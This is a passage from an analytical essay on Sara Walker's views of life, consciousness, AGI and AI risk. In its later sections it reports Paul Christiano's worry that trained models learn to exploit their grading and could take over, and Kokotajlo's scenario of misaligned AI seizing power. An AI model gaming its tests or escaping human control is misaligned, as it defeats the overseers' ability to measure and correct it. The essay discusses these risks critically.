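The value 64 helps because it lines up the two pointers at the same position in neighbouring programs. So well-chosen randomness produces replicators faster than interaction does. Replicators still need interaction to take over, because they need neighbours to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from copying newly combined pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

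The revised account fits Walker's theory fairly well. She says only complex objects need selection, and a minimal copying program in this language is just four bytes long. Chance can produce a program that simple, and copying then makes it abundant. The soup would be evidence against her theory if chance alone kept producing complicated programs in large numbers.

### What would favour each side

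The best evidence for Agüera y Arcas's view would be a soup that keeps producing more complicated programs indefinitely without anyone setting it a goal. His group hasn't achieved this yet. Knierim and colleagues say that joining short programs is not an effective model of how organisms recombine genes, and that finding a good model remains an open problem. The best evidence for Carroll's view would be a simulation of a cell that uses only known particle physics and grows and divides as a real cell does.

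To show that life requires new physics, Walker needs a living system that departs from what the known laws of physics predict, or a chemical system that does something no digital simulation could reproduce, even with unlimited computing power. A chemical brain that only outperformed the machines of 2025 would confirm her engineering forecast but wouldn't show that life requires new physics.

She described another possible test to The Conversation. Robots would steer chemical mixtures until one began to generate its own complexity in an open-ended way, and researchers would measure when that happened. A positive result would be a major success for assembly theory, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about computation, because Agüera y Arcas could say that the chemicals had started to compute.

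### Consciousness

Walker treats consciousness as a separate problem from both life and intelligence. In 2018 she told Big Biology that the hard question about consciousness is why we have inner experience, and the hard question about life is why anything going on inside a system, such as a thought, should affect the world outside. She considers the two problems related. She expects science to solve life first, then consciousness, perhaps in the next century, and to unify the two a couple of hundred years from now. She thinks AI will help a lot with consciousness.

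Walker had just said that AI systems were already alive, but when Art Woods asked when AI would be conscious, she called that "a totally different question". She said that AI is not about consciousness and that people often confuse consciousness with intelligence. She thought that "you have to have the physical media right", but immediately added that she didn't know. She said people who build complex chemical systems might make something conscious before anyone does it in silicon, because of the "dynamic possibilities" in chemistry.

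She offered this as a guess, and didn't say which dynamics matter or why silicon lacks them. She also pointed out that consciousness is hard to assess even in people, let alone machines. The same difficulty applies to her chemical systems, since nobody would know how to tell whether one of them had become conscious first.

Agüera y Arcas isn't sure that life and intelligence are different. He told Cashin-Garbutt that almost everything alive can probably feel, possibly including single cells, because pain and pleasure help a creature avoid harm and find food. His team had run psychological experiments on AI models, including some about pleasure and pain, and he said that the models have everything people have, "as far as we can tell". He answered the objection that this is only behaviour by asking how anyone could prove that the models were faking it. His argument from survival doesn't easily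 apply to language models, because they can learn to write about pain from human text without ever having had to avoid an injury. It is safer to separate intelligence and life from experience, as Walker does, because a system can be intelligent, and even alive by her definition, without anyone knowing whether it experiences anything.

When she spoke to Bailey in 2025, she mentioned consciousness mainly as a popular subject, along with AI. She said she loves such questions but sometimes wants to shake people and ask why they don't care about the origin of life. She also warned against being confused by large language models and "thinking that they have properties they don't", but didn't say which properties she meant.

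Walker's confidence about agency has grown more than her confidence about consciousness. In 2020 she told Carroll that her research group had been trying to drop the words "consciousness" and "free will" because they were too loaded to be useful. Five years later, she told Bailey that agency and free will are "very natural features of this physics", but she made no such claim for consciousness in that interview.

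## What she says about AGI, superintelligence and AI risk

In summer 2024, Lex Fridman asked Walker on his podcast whether language models could show qualities of life, consciousness or intelligence. She thought they already did, "but not in the way I hear popularly discussed". She saw them as signs of intelligence and parts of a larger system, and doubted that any single model has all the properties people attribute to it.

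Walker described language as a changing pattern that for most of history was spread over many human brains. Writing and printing stored pieces of it, but people can't converse with a book. They can converse with a language model because it also stores some of the pattern's behaviour. "We've actually put collective intelligence in a box," she said. She likened the model to a genome, and also to a crystal, because training fixes the language of a particular moment. Fridman thought a crystal must be limited in what it can do. Walker replied that each model captures only its own moment, but people keep developing the technology.

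This is a good description of a model that has only learned to predict human text. It fits less well when developers also train the model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, because the model can then find methods that nobody wrote down.

### Unlike us, and still capable

Walker says that nobody is building "human-like intelligences", and part of her complaint is about vocabulary. When Bailey read her a systems engineer's remark that "technology" had become a "bloated umbrella", she said the same of "artificial intelligence". She also told Fridman she doesn't know how to say how much smarter one person is than another, because people usually talk about particular abilities.

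She is probably right that current systems work very differently from people. But claims about AGI are usually about which tasks a system can do, however it does them. A result from November 2026 shows how capable an unfamiliar kind of system can be. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of human work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4. If the system had only crystallized what people had already written about the problem, it would more likely have produced the answer 2.

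Walker also borrows an argument from the physicist David Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If so, no higher kind of mind could understand something that people can't. Walker told Fridman that an AGI would in some sense be another universal explainer. A computer might be much better at factoring large numbers, but it wouldn't therefore understand a broader range of things than a person can.

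Even if Deutsch is right that people and AIs can understand the same things in principle, one could be much faster than the other. A company that understands in a week what its rival will understand in ten years can win without a higher kind of mind. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the answer is no, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the model's argument. So people could follow the reasoning, as Deutsch would expect, but nobody had found it before.

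Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* also appears in the show notes to The Generalist's *What Makes Something Alive?* (2025). According to the programme, Walker sees "fundamental differences between computation and physical construction". These differences might limit a program that can only produce text, but they matter less once software controls machines such as Cronin's chemputer, which makes molecules.

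### The machine in a box

Walker gave Fridman two descriptions of AI. In one, it extends human abilities, as telescopes extended eyesight, and the whole global system becomes more intelligent. In the other, people are building a "super machine in a box" that will kill everybody. She called the second "a bad science fiction narrative" and said it doesn't match any technology people are building.

Both could be partly true. A telescope only extends eyesight, whereas an AI agent can carry out a long task and choose the steps itself. The box is also a weaker case than the one worried people have in mind, because companies connect their models to the internet, to business software and to one another. Walker herself says that our technologies are "deeply integrated with the social organism", which would give a dangerous system many more ways to do harm than it would have in a sealed box.

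### What no machine can know

Walker told Bailey that even "supposedly superintelligent machines" can't know everything, because foundational principles from the last century rule it out. She didn't name the principles, but she had mentioned Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to Fridman when talking about holes in mathematics. In 1931 Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a machine could list them, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from them. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

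These theorems rule out omniscience, at least about mathematics. But nobody has shown that people are exempt from them, and they don't limit machines to human ability or just above it. Turing's result implies that no software can find every bug in every program. Software could still find far more bugs than the best engineers do, and superintelligence requires only that sort of advantage.

Walker's other reason is more specific to her theory. She told Bailey that some problems will stay out of reach until enough cultural history has passed. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she gave the theory of gravitation as an example. Several centuries ago, nobody could have asked whether the singularities inside black holes are physically real, because the question depends on ideas that didn't exist yet.

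A machine might have to go through the intermediate ideas too, but it could do so quickly. OpenAI published its faster way of multiplying matrices in October 2026, and the proof that no method can do better followed in November. The model probably needed the decades of human work that came before, as Walker would expect, but the remaining steps took very little time.

### Avoidable and likely

Walker dislikes the word "inevitable" because she thinks it closes off the future. She told Bailey she hopes people will "make good choices about what future they want".

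Her own examples make this less reassuring. In Noema, Walker wrote that the change from single cells to multicellular bodies wasn't inevitable, yet it has happened independently at least 25 times. She also described "thinking" technologies as something we might expect as societies grow. In 2018 she told Big Biology her gut feeling was that most planets would evolve toward intelligence once life started. An outcome that is avoidable every time can still be very likely, and anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI mostly needs to know how likely it is.

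Her objection is stronger against developers who call AGI inevitable while building it, because "inevitable" makes a business decision sound like a law of nature. It is equally strong against pessimists who consider catastrophe certain.

### Control and descendants

In 2018 Walker told Big Biology that she was interested in the control problem, which is how to keep a very capable AI system doing what people want, but said, "I don't know how to approach that problem yet." She had talked to many people who work on it, and wanted to approach it from planetary science by asking how AI fits into earlier transitions of the whole planet. She thought she might have more to say in a couple of years. When she talked to Fridman six years later, she had a broader account of people and technology but still no method for controlling AI.

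In the same interview, Art Woods said he hoped AI wouldn't gain "top-down causal control over us", borrowing a term from her theory. Walker expected some kind of hybrid instead, and said she had no qualms about our progeny being AI.

She also mentioned an argument, which she attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that every species goes extinct, so AI will either make us immortal or kill us. "We're not going to last forever anyway," she said, before calling the work on AI critically important. She really liked the efforts of groups such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, to make AI good for humanity, though she added that it is hard to understand what that means. Her remark about extinction is poor consolation, because people now alive have a strong interest in whether humanity ends in ten years or in a million.

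A deeper problem with treating AI as our progeny is that it gives a parent no basis for deciding which future to want for a child. People might choose over many generations to merge with machines, or machines might kill everyone and carry on. In both cases the machines belong to our lineage, because we made them.

Walker also said that people worry about AI taking over when "it already took over", since technology dominates so much of life. (The transcript credits the remark to Woods, but it belongs to the same misattributed answer as the screwdriver.) She thought this was different rather than bad, although it could become bad, as eating too much chocolate can. Someone who eats too much chocolate can still stop, but the takeovers that worry safety researchers go beyond this kind of dependence, because people can no longer stop the system or change what it does.

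### Whether a takeover needs a villain

By 2024, Walker was describing a "co-evolution between humans and technology". She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people still maintain much of the balance between the two. She said the balance would shift toward technology only if there were some very bad human actors, "which is a real risk", or some other dynamic. She started to describe that dynamic but couldn't see how it would work unless people were pushing in that direction.

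Much of her fear is about people misusing AI. She mentioned deepfakes, faked kidnappings, child sexual abuse material and AI control of weapons, and called for new laws and guardrails. When Fridman brought up the pace of change, she agreed that it was scary. She regards talk of AI doomsday as society's immune response, and thinks it is good that people overscare themselves so that they will act sooner.

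Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. He told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

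This supplies a dynamic like the one Walker couldn't describe, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Developers want a helpful model, but they can select only for what they measure. If cheating sometimes scores well, training will strengthen whatever produces the cheating. Walker should find this easy to accept, because it is an argument about selection. She told Fridman that the more selection an object has in its past, the more it can select among possible futures. A heavily trained AI system has a lot of selection in its past, so her idea gives a reason to watch it.

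Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in September 2025, argues that AGI could arrive by 2029. In his scenario, AI 2027, a race between the United States and China speeds up the development of superintelligence and could end in a takeover by AI whose goals differ from ours. People push AI in that direction, as Walker thought they would have to, but the takeover could happen without any of them wanting it.

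Christiano's figure of three years is a personal judgement and may well be wrong, but he names a mechanism that researchers can look for in models today. Walker doesn't name anything that would keep the balance on the human side if people behaved reasonably well. She also told Fridman that we won't understand how these technologies threaten us for another century or two, if ever, and that she was certain the threats are not the ones people describe now. It is hard to see how she can be certain of that if nobody understands the real threats yet.

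### The oxygen precedent

In Noema, Walker grants that machines replacing biological life is "the stuff of nightmares", but says that people who fear technology as something artificial overlook its role in evolution. She had told Big Biology in 2018 that people wrongly consider both AI and climate change unnatural, when life has changed the planet's climate dramatically many times.

One of those changes, the Great Oxidation of about 2.5 billion years ago, is a good test of how much comfort to take from the word "natural". Cyanobacteria had evolved a way to use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen as waste. The gas built up in the atmosphere and radically changed the climate. Walker, who counts the light-harvesting machinery as a technology, notes that the oxygen later helped make multicellular life possible, so we have reason to be glad of it.

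Most microbes alive at the time had evolved without oxygen, which damages cells that have no defences against it. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils. Some lineages that avoid oxygen still live in places such as deep mud and animal guts. The cyanobacteria that released the oxygen caused this harm through a natural process, without intent. If AI is a comparable innovation, people could end up like the microbes that couldn't tolerate oxygen.

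Walker told Fridman that the biosphere didn't eliminate its past when it invented a new species, and that new things build on old ones. That is true of life as a whole, and microbes living in mud are evidence for it, but it doesn't protect any particular species. In the Noema essay, she also cites researchers who point out that life has sometimes failed to keep the planet habitable for much of what lived on it, which led to large-scale extinctions.

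Her most persuasive answer is that people are in a different position from bacteria. She told Big Biology that today's climate change is different because "we are cognitively aware of it" and can do something about it. She was talking about the climate, but the point also applies to AI. In Noema she gives global monitoring of the planet's health as an example of planetary-scale computation, provided people can use the data to respond.

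Awareness gives us a chance that the microbes never had, but only if people keep their measurements accurate and act on them in time. People have known about global warming for decades and are still causing it. AI adds a difficulty that the climate doesn't have. If models learn to game their tests, as Christiano fears, the tests will become less reliable as the danger grows.

### Claims that bear on a decision

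Walker told Fridman that AI is life, that technology has already taken over, and that the origin of life is now happening again in the technosphere. These claims place AI in a much longer history, but they don't establish whether pausing the training of more powerful models would be better than continuing it. Legislators debating a pause could accept all three claims and still vote as they had planned.

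Legislators could act on Walker's call for laws against misuse, although most of them would probably support such laws without assembly theory. Her view of co-evolution could be more useful. She says that our technologies "live at the societal level", so it makes little sense to consider them apart from the people around them. A regulator who agreed would test how a model answers questions in isolation, and also what happens when a company gives thousands of copies of it access to its systems and its staff begin to rely on those copies.

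The claim that the future is open matters most when someone argues that a pause is pointless because a rival will build the system anyway. Walker's theory can't show that the rival would stop, but it is a reason to treat the rival's behaviour as open to influence, for example through a treaty and inspections, before giving up on a pause.
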